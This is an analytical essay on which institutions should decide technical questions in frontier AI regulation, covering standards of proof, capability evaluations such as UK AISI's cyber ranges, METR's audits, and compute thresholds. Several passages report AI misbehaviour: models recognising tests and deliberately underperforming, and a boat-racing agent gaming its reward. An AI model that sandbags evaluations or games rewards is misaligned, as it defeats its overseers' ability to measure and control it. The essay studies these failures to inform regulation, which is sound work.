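# Which institutions should settle technical questions in frontier AI regulation

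## What are the technical questions, and which institutions could decide them?

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Each law defines these models in its own way. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines them as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Applying such a law requires technical decisions about whether a model can do something dangerous and whether the precautions around it work. Those decisions have to bind a company that may know far more about the model than anyone else does. Legislatures, expert agencies and courts could each make them, and perhaps private evaluators could too.

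In a typical case, a developer has built a model that might help attackers break into computer networks. Whether the developer may release it depends on five questions, and engineers can answer only some of them.

### Five questions inside one release decision

**What does the statute mean?** A statute's wording determines which risks it covers. SB 53, California's frontier AI law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model could contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain routes to that harm qualify. One is a cyberattack that the model conducts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It is unclear whether a criminal who picks the target, starts the model and reads the results the next morning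 has exercised meaningful oversight. If the criminal instead works alongside the model throughout and uses it as an adviser, the clause hardly seems to apply, however skilled the model is, and the separate clause on expert-level help covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These are questions of law, so experiments on the model can't settle them.

**What can the model do?** This is a question of fact. Developers and government testers try to answer it with capability evaluations, which are tests of a model's abilities, especially dangerous ones. The main government testers are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

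**What would follow from release?** Answering this requires a prediction. A model that can help an attacker find a security flaw in a network can also help the network's owner find it. Anderljung and colleagues noted that automated discovery of software flaws could eventually help defense more than offense, provided that defenders find and patch the flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Whether they will depends on how quickly organizations such as hospitals install updates, who gets access to the model first, and what rival models already offer. Experts can disagree about these factors even when they agree about every test result.

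**How much risk is acceptable?** This is a question of value, because no discovery about AI could show that one threshold is right and another wrong. California Assembly staff, analyzing an earlier draft of SB 53, described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The enacted text sets the number at 50 and counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

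**What remedy fits?** Anderljung and colleagues listed options ranging from unrestricted release to no release. Between these is release with safeguards, such as a filter on requests, that keep people from using a model's dangerous capabilities. Choosing among the options involves all the kinds of question above. The statute limits what a decision maker may order, somebody must predict whether the filter will work, and somebody must judge whether honest security researchers should lose a useful tool because criminals might want it.

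Legislators sometimes raise all five questions in a single phrase. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Anyone applying that ban would have had to interpret it, test the model, forecast the consequences and decide how much risk a reasonable person would accept. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature dropped the ban in later negotiations, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

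People call such a judgment "technical" because the evidence is technical, but how much evidence to require is a value choice. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *R* the harm from releasing a dangerous model and *W* the harm from withholding a harmless one. Withholding does less expected harm when *p* × *R* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently when *p* > *W* / (*W* + *R*). If a wrongful release is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the decision maker should withhold the model at any probability above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Lawyers call this threshold the standard of proof, meaning how probable a fact must be before a decision maker may act on it. Testers can estimate *p*, but they can't measure *R* and *W* in a laboratory, because those depend on whose losses count and for how much. A scientist who reports that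 "the evidence does not show the model to be dangerous" has therefore already chosen a threshold, perhaps without noticing.

Sending the question to experts doesn't remove this problem. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer quotes an older observation that a legislature that takes an issue "out of politics" by giving it to an agency changes only where the issue is decided.

### How a legislature, an agency and a court decide

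A legislature acts when a member introduces a bill and enough colleagues vote for it, and nobody can force it to act. Its members learn about technology mainly from committee hearings and lobbyists, and Scherer points out that only the few who sit on the relevant committee hear the experts. Legislatures can act within months. California's legislators introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, and it became law on September 29. New York took longer. Hochul signed the final version of that state's law on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Legislators can correct mistakes by amending the statute, voters can replace them, and courts can strike down a law that conflicts with the constitution.

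Legislators can write a technical threshold into the statute. This can be a compute threshold, set at an amount of training computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or a capability threshold, based on what a model can do. Legislators can also delegate, giving another body the power to make the rules or decisions. New York's legislators delegated in part by giving rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

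Such a grant usually goes to an agency, whose staff can act on their own initiative, investigate, and work on one subject all year, within the powers the legislature has given them. In Europe this agency is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Agencies have two main tools. One is rulemaking, in which staff write a general rule for every company it covers. A US federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments from anyone, and explain its final choice. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that criteria for certifying AI models would probably have to go through this procedure. It can take years; changing one number in the US air-quality standard for fine particles took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation (Caputo, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, 2026).

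The other tool is the individual order, a decision about one company or one model. An order can come much faster because the staff have only one case to consider, but it gives the next developer less guidance. Legislators can correct an agency by cutting its budget, calling its officials to hearings or taking back the power they gave it, and courts can correct it if somebody sues.

Judges can act only when someone brings a lawsuit, and two kinds matter here. In judicial review, a company or an opponent asks the court whether a government body acted lawfully, and the judges must decide how much deference, or weight, to give that body's judgment over their own. From 1984 to 2024, US courts followed Chevron deference, under which they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered. The second kind doesn't require an earlier agency decision. An injured person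 sues the developer for damages, or a public lawyer seeks a penalty, as California's attorney general may do under SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). A legislature chooses between these routes when it writes the law. Law & Liberty's *Competition Between Courts and Agencies* compares Congress to a customer choosing between courts and agencies as rival suppliers, either of which may depart from what Congress wanted.

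The parties to a lawsuit decide what evidence the court sees. Scherer notes that judges in most places can call their own witnesses, but few do, and jurors are not allowed to investigate at all. A court can therefore learn a great deal about one product but little about the industry around it.

Courts can take more than a year to settle a dispute, even one about law with no model to test. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Kelly Slaughter from the US Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, and a federal judge ruled in her favor that July, as reported in the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. The Supreme Court ruled for Trump on June 29, 2026, fifteen months after the dismissal. The case also shows how correction works in courts. The trial judge had followed a precedent from 1935, which the Supreme Court then discarded, as only it could.

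### Control before release, liability after harm

Agencies and legislatures can require a license, a test or a safeguard before anyone gets hurt. Courts mostly act afterwards, by awarding damages, though the threat of damages also influences what developers do beforehand.

Liability is harder to apply in the network case, though. The attackers may be abroad and unknown, and a hospital that sues the developer would have to show that the attack succeeded because of the model and would have failed with other tools. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* lists similar obstacles for AI in general: harms tend to occur at scale, causes are hard to trace, and action may be needed before any injury occurs. The article also warns that regulating risk in advance is itself a significant normative choice, with problems familiar from other fields.

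The weakness of control before release is that the least evidence is available then. Scherer concedes that public operation may sometimes be the only way to learn which AI systems cause harm. A mistaken refusal is also hard to detect, because nobody can identify the attacks that a withheld model would have helped defenders stop.

### Five criteria for comparing them

Five criteria cover most of what people argue about when they argue over who should decide.

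The obvious consideration is knowledge, both what an institution's staff already understand and what evidence they can obtain. Agencies usually have more of it than legislatures and courts, but Scherer doubted that this advantage would last for new technology, where the few specialists can earn far more in industry. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, by two Norm Ai employees, therefore urges agencies to hire computer scientists and AI researchers. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, thought the shortage serious enough to propose licensing private regulators instead.

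Speed means how long an institution takes to make a first decision and how long it takes to revise it. An agency may issue an order quickly but take a very long time to make a rule.

A decision maker who lacks independence may bend to politicians or to the companies under review. The Slaughter ruling weakened protection from politicians in the United States. The Supreme Court voted 6–3 to overturn the precedent that had kept presidents from removing members of independent agencies at will, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The court treated the Federal Reserve differently, according to the title of the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

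Public accountability means that citizens can find out who made a decision and do something about it. It conflicts with the other criteria. If a president can fire an agency's head, voters have one person to blame, but the agency's experts have less room to deliver an unwelcome finding. Accountability also conflicts with knowledge. Government needs expertise to handle complex technology, but the more expert it becomes, the harder it is for courts, legislators and the public to follow what it is doing, a problem Caputo calls the "capability-accountability trap".

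The last criterion is whether errors can be corrected. Someone must be able to notice a mistake, have standing to challenge it, and get it reversed in time. A developer whose release is wrongly blocked knows at once and can appeal. But if a release is wrongly allowed and the model's files are already public, it may be too late to undo the mistake.

### Komesar's argument: compared with what?

No institution does well on all five, so an institution's flaws matter only in comparison with those of the others that could realistically do the job. Showing that legislators don't understand AI or that courts are slow isn't enough to justify handing the job to somebody else. The law professor Neil Komesar criticized this kind of argument in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994). He argued that scholars concentrate on which goals the law should pursue and neglect the choice of who will pursue them, when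 the market, the political process and the courts are all huge, complicated and imperfect. Skeel (2013) points out that courts may be bad at handling small harms to many victims and still be better than the alternatives, and that another institution may be better even at things courts do well.

*The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (Cole, 2013) traces the idea to the economist Ronald Coase and describes how people who ignore it call for government when markets fail, then for markets when government fails, and repeat the cycle. One of the people Komesar criticized was Richard Epstein, a legal scholar who wanted courts to compensate many more property owners for losses caused by regulation. Epstein had found faults in legislatures but had not accounted for the burden his proposal would place on courts. Komesar granted that there was much to be said for the proposal, but objected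 that it would lead to so many claims that the judiciary would have to grow until it became a different kind of institution.

Komesar compares institutions mainly by participation, meaning who manages to be heard and how difficult it is for them. Shaffer (2013), in *Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism*, explains that every institution hears some people better than others. Organized groups do well in politics, and people with money do well in court. Majorities can also ignore what a policy does to a few. In the network case, the developer has a great deal at stake and can pay lawyers and lobbyists, while the patients of a hospital that criminals will attack two years from now don't yet know they have a stake. That imbalance exists in every forum, so finding it in one is weak evidence against that forum. After a frightening attack, the bias may reverse, with an alarmed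 public backing restrictions that burden a small number of security researchers.

Regulators' lack of knowledge is a reason to leave technical questions to AI developers only if someone has shown that developers would decide them better. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, written after a 2026 executive order on advanced AI, argues that asking who should regulate is a mistake, because neither federal nor state officials know enough to do it and politics would steadily turn limited oversight into expansive control. Both claims may be true, but if nobody in government decides, developers will, and they have products to sell and will not bear most of the damage from an attack.

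Komesar's method doesn't produce a score. Cole would measure institutions by their effect on social welfare, but Shaffer thinks it presumptuous to set a single goal for every policy. Shaffer also calls the framework empty without close study of how particular institutions behave. The choice of how much speed to trade for accountability also depends on values.

The philosopher John Danaher made an early comparison of this kind for AI in *Is Anyone Competent to Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* (2015), which works through Scherer's analysis of legislatures, agencies and courts but leaves out the market. The copy of the post hosted by IEET describes legislatures as the best judges of values and public interests, and agencies as the best authors of detailed standards. Courts can gather good evidence about a single case, but they act after the harm has occurred, change the law in small steps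 and tend, with hindsight, to overestimate the danger.

Under Scherer's plan, a legislature would set the goals and create an agency to certify AI systems as safe. Certification would be voluntary. Courts would apply limited liability to developers who obtained it and strict liability to those who did not. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if it was not careless.

Danaher called the plan clever and raised two objections. One was that AI developers might be scattered networks of people whom no regulator could reach. That worry has less force for frontier models, at least for now, because the heaviest duties in SB 53 fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which regulators can easily find. His other objection is now the stronger one. If AI systems do things that their designers did not anticipate, an agency's experts may be unable to certify one as safe.

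## How far can anyone rely on tests of what a model can do?

Danaher's worry about certification depends on how good the tests are. Agencies, judges, private evaluators and developers will all rely mostly on capability evaluations to learn what a model can do. If those tests were weak, they would all have to guess, whichever institution the law put in charge.

### How a capability evaluation works

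Evaluators start by choosing a danger and describing it precisely enough to test. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when a person gives it only a broad goal. OpenAI wrote this capability threshold for itself. Nobody can measure it directly, because evaluators can't let a model attack real power grids.

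Evaluators therefore build substitute tasks. For hacking, the simplest are puzzles that each test one skill. UK AISI points out that real attackers have to chain dozens of steps across many machines, so it also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into. In a range called The Last Ones, a model must complete 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. UK AISI estimated that people would need about 20 hours.

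Next, evaluators try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They give the model tools and instructions, let it work for a long time, and repeat the attempt. They often switch off its safeguards to learn what it could do for someone who got around them. Finally, they compare the results with the threshold, which takes judgment because the results come from a simulated network and the threshold refers to real ones.

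### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because the evaluators may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, but it succeeded in only 3 of UK AISI's 10 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, a team that stopped after three attempts would have seen only failures about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 34%), and might then have reported that the model couldn't finish the test.

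Results also change between versions of a model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model doubled the earlier score. In 3 of 10 tries, the newer checkpoint also solved a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before. Both checkpoints had the same name, so an approval that identified only "Claude Mythos Preview" would have covered abilities that nobody had measured.

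Evaluators also decide how much computation to allow. UK AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. It measures length by how long a human expert would take. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 UK AISI estimated this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate three months earlier was a doubling every eight months, and newer models have since overtaken the February projection too. The February figure assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through an attack fails the test, but a well-funded attacker could buy more.

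A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, for example by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common, and models' hidden capabilities stronger, than the company believes. Evaluators can deal with bad luck by running more attempts and with poor tools by supplying better ones, but neither remedy works on a model that holds back every time.

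A model's success on a test shows only what it can do under the conditions of that test. UK AISI has acknowledged that its cyber ranges lack active defenders and defensive software, and that models face no penalty for setting off alerts. A clumsy attack that a security team would have stopped can therefore succeed there.

### What a simulated break-in shows

The network test that UK AISI published in December 2026 produced about as clear a success as an evaluator could get. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier test networks had contained a weak path for models to find. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Zero Energy had no such path and followed many of the practices that security professionals recommend, and Britain's National Cyber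 Security Centre reviewed its design.

Three OpenAI models attempted it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra got in on all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. UK AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which was new behavior in its ranges. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

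Twelve successes in twelve runs are unlikely to be luck, since a model with a 75% success rate would manage that only about once in thirty times. But repeating a test can't correct for conditions that every run shares. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main ones: the safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The error makes the result weaker evidence about an outsider who begins with less access. The absence of a security team may matter more, since a typical run would have given a real one 15 hours to notice something.

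Testing with the safeguards off was reasonable, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not describe models in public use. Measuring how well the safeguards work requires a separate test. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as account monitoring, would still need to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. An official deciding on a release needs both results, because a highly capable model with strong safeguards may be safer to release than a less capable one with none.

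UK AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that the two Astra models reached the company's Critical threshold. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives more mixed results, from tests that included real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, called Elite. The gap between the two models was wider in another evaluator's test, where GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did. The tests measured different things, so if a law makes release depend on "testing", the result will depend on who chooses the test.

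When OpenAI first discussed the coming Astra model, it wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, and it strengthened its security and its testing of safeguards on that basis. OpenAI had chosen a cautious standard of proof, because failing to rule out a danger is much easier than proving it.

### When the company holds the evidence

Zero Energy can no longer distinguish between models that solve it every time, so evaluators will need a harder test. The problem extends beyond hacking. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, also studies how well they can do AI research. Its staff found that these abilities were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

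An evaluator can also go inside the company and look at its data. METR did this at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. If it was, models might improve faster than people could check them. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the threshold that Anthropic's safety policy sets for this speedup. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

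A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computation and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On the team's main measure, an index that combines many tests into one scale, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

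The threshold of 2 falls well inside that interval. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and dropped to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from these choices, and collecting more scores of the same kind won't remove it.

Outsiders can't check the rest of METR's case. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason to keep the evidence from rivals, since publishing it could speed up what METR was worried about, but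 a government body could read it in confidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is hinting at a stronger case than it was free to publish, and wants Congress to subpoena the company and read the full report.

METR also criticized what Anthropic had told the public in August. In its risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There, the company put its central estimate just under 2 and considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

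A difference of 0.03 means nothing when reasonable methods disagree by more than 1. Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate but implied more precision than the data had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, though it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed it. On November 10 the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed.

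Few evaluators get this much access. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. All of these count as outside reviews, and any of them could satisfy a law that merely requires one.

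But even a reader with limited access can find mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about model use, which METR thought revealed little about overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

### When experts disagree

Some technical questions can't be answered with a test score. Experts have to judge whether one plan for making a model safe is better than another, and they can read the same evidence differently. At Anthropic, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left both its own researchers and the company's significantly uncertain.

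Suppose, for illustration, that two experts independently compare the same pair of safety plans, and each has a 75% chance of picking the better one. They will disagree 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). Even when they agree, they will be wrong one time in ten.

If real experts are about that reliable, a single expert's opinion of a safeguard is useful but far from conclusive. Two competent panels could reach different verdicts on the same safety plan, and an appeal court would have trouble saying which was wrong.

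### From a test result to a decision

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and has a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 15% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 135 of the 900 safe models. A flagged model therefore has an 80 in 215 chance of being dangerous, or about 37%. Of the 785 models it didn't flag, 20 would be dangerous, or about 2.5%.

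A flagged model is still more likely to be safe than dangerous, because safe models are so much more common. These figures are invented, and real regulators would struggle to find the true ones. There are few frontier models, and nobody has a list of the truly dangerous ones to check a test against. If dangerous models recognized the test and held back, so that it caught only 40% of them, the risk after a clean result would rise from 2.5% to about 7%. The result also depends on the starting estimate. A regulator who initially put the risk at 30% would put it at 70% after a flag. Even well-informed people can get their starting estimates wrong. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

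What should the regulator do at 37%? The rule from the earlier release example applies. Let *B* be the loss from wrongly blocking a safe model and *H* the loss from wrongly allowing a dangerous one (*W* and *R* in that example). Blocking is better when the probability of danger, *p*, is high enough that

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

Many civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. This sets *B* equal to *H*, which makes the threshold 50%, so a regulator who applied it would allow the model at 37%. Another regulator, who thinks a wrongful release is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, has a threshold of 10% and would block it. They agree about the test and the probability, so a further experiment would lead them to the same decision only if it moved the probability above 50% or below 10%.

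The first regulator would allow the model whatever the test result, because neither result takes the probability above 50%. A regulator who considers wrongly allowing a model 50 times as bad as wrongly blocking one has a threshold of about 2%, and would block the model even after a clean result. With these numbers, the test can change the decision only if that ratio is between about 1.7 and 38.

Better tests would help, but the choice of a standard of proof can matter as much as the quality of the test. If evaluators cut the rate of false alarms from 15% to 5%, a flag would mean a 64% chance of danger, and the first two regulators would both block the model. That improvement could take years of research, while a legislature could get the same result by writing a 10% threshold into the law.

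## Can a legislature fix the technical lines itself?

Legislators could write a standard of proof into a frontier AI law, but so far they have mostly set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. The laws in California, New York and the European Union all use such thresholds to identify the most capable models.

Legislators have a good claim to draw that line. Its position determines which companies pay for safety rules and how much risk everyone else accepts, and voters can remove the legislators who chose it. The rule is public before anyone has to obey it. A developer also knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, whereas nobody knows what the model will be able to do until later. A numerical limit also leaves less to litigate, because a judge can check whether a company used more than 10^26 operations mostly from its records, but would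 need to hear experts on both sides to decide whether a model poses an "unreasonable risk".

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires state officials who advise on new definitions to consider some of these advantages: how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can check the answer. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a law article, illustrates the point with speed limits. "Speed Limit 55" is much easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50.

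### Three laws and two numbers

| Law | Compute threshold | Other tests | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | A revenue test, as in California | Probably only the legislature |
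| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The developer may show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones | The European Commission |

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Alston & Bird, while New York's law is still a few weeks from taking effect. New York's legislators originally added a second condition, that the computation had cost at least $100 million, and they covered distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones. They removed both provisions in March 2026 to match California, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The cost condition was useful because the amount of computation needed to meet it would have risen automatically as computation got cheaper.

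SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions annually, starting by January 1, 2027, but can only make recommendations to the legislature. New York's financial regulator can make rules under the RAISE Act, but an agency that implements a statute can't ordinarily rewrite a number in the statute's text.

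The 10^26 threshold had little scientific basis. Maldonado traces it to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which came out before any model on the market had exceeded that threshold. Supporters of SB 1047, which used the same figure, mostly defended it as a rough way to cover the next generation of models.

### How to count a training run

Engineers estimate the computation used in training with the formula

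C = 6ND,

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. To process one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2*N* operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or 4*N*. That makes 6*N* operations for every token.

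Training a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13) takes 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This is more than three times the EU's line but 36% of California's. With the same data, the developer would need a model of about 1.1 trillion parameters to cross California's line.

The formula covers only the main training run, but SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported industry estimates that this later training used 10% to 20% of total compute, and many observers expected the share to rise. At 20%, the model in the example would total 4.5 × 10^25 operations. It would cross California's line only if later training exceeded 64% of the total.

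The formula leaves unclear which computation to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a failed run that it restarts from a saved copy, or the computation that one model uses to write training data for another. The second question could decide whether the law applies. Suppose a model with 2 trillion parameters writes 30 trillion tokens, and the developer trains a new model with 200 billion parameters on them. Training the new model takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Writing the data takes another 1.2 × 10^26, at 2*N* operations per token. The new model is well below California's line unless the writing counts, and SB 53 does not mention the computation used to create data. Developers and regulators could argue about that in court for some time, so the line may lead to more litigation than its supporters hope.

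### Why the number drifts away from the danger

Even a perfect count of computation would measure only what went into a model. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* cites a simple image-recognition model that cost $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold drop. If the computation available for a given sum doubled every two years, as the article assumes, cheaper hardware alone would have cut the cost only fourfold. Better methods presumably account for much of the rest.

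Suppose the legal threshold stays fixed while the computation developers need to reach a given ability halves each year. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would fall under SB 53. Two years later, another developer could match it with 5 × 10^25 operations and have no obligations under that law, although the second model would be just as dangerous.

Distillation weakens the link further, because a small model can reproduce much of a large model's behavior at a fraction of the cost. New York's original bill addressed distillation directly, but the final law doesn't.

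Developers can also improve a model's results after training by using more computation when it answers a question. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better on many tasks when it had longer to think, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. They thought SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. A training threshold also doesn't distinguish one copy of a small model from several hundred copies working together on an attack. UK AISI's hacking estimates depended on how many tokens a model could use, which a law that counts only training computation would not take into account.

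The line may miss some dangerous models, and it will cover more and more ordinary ones. Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 operations in February 2025. Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will be above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's revenue test will exempt small developers from the heaviest duties, but every developer above the line must still publish a report on each new model.

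### When a legal proxy fails

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* explains this as a common failure of rules about new technology. Lawmakers often can't measure what they care about, so they regulate a measurable proxy instead. Misspecification occurs when the proxy stops serving the rule's purpose. The idea comes from AI research. In 2016 OpenAI researchers rewarded an AI system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, assuming it would try to win. Instead, it drove in circles, collecting points and crashing into other boats.

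Legislatures have drawn technical definitions both too narrowly and too broadly. In 1992 Congress passed a law requiring royalties on digital audio recorders, but its definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court admitted that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but ruled for the manufacturer because the text was plain. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, so legislators had to repeal it and write another.

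One of the article's remedies is to state a law's purpose in its text, so that courts can use it to interpret doubtful terms. SB 53's legislators did this when they wrote that the law should track the frontier of AI research without burdening smaller companies behind it. They also told courts to construe the act liberally. Such language might help a judge decide whether creating training data counts as training, but it can't help with the threshold, because no judge can read "greater than 10^26" to include 5 × 10^25.

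### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of trying to pick out dangerous models. The law would cover any company spending more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, and the duties would apply to everything risky that the company does.

Ball and Ramakrishnan base their argument on a comparison between drugs and banks. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, which works because drug development is slow and manufacturers seldom do anything that makes a pill more dangerous once it is on the market. Financial regulators supervise the whole bank because a failure inside it can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, and neither danger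 depends on how much computation went into a particular model. Legislators would also find it easier to keep track of five or ten large companies than of changing training techniques.

The trigger also has gaps. A small company that distills a powerful model would fall outside it, and SB 53's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. Coverage depends, too, on whether the trigger measures spending or revenue. A laboratory that spent $2 billion on research and had no revenue would be above Ball and Ramakrishnan's line but outside SB 53's heaviest duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition also covers research aimed at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and lawyers could argue for years about what meets that description.

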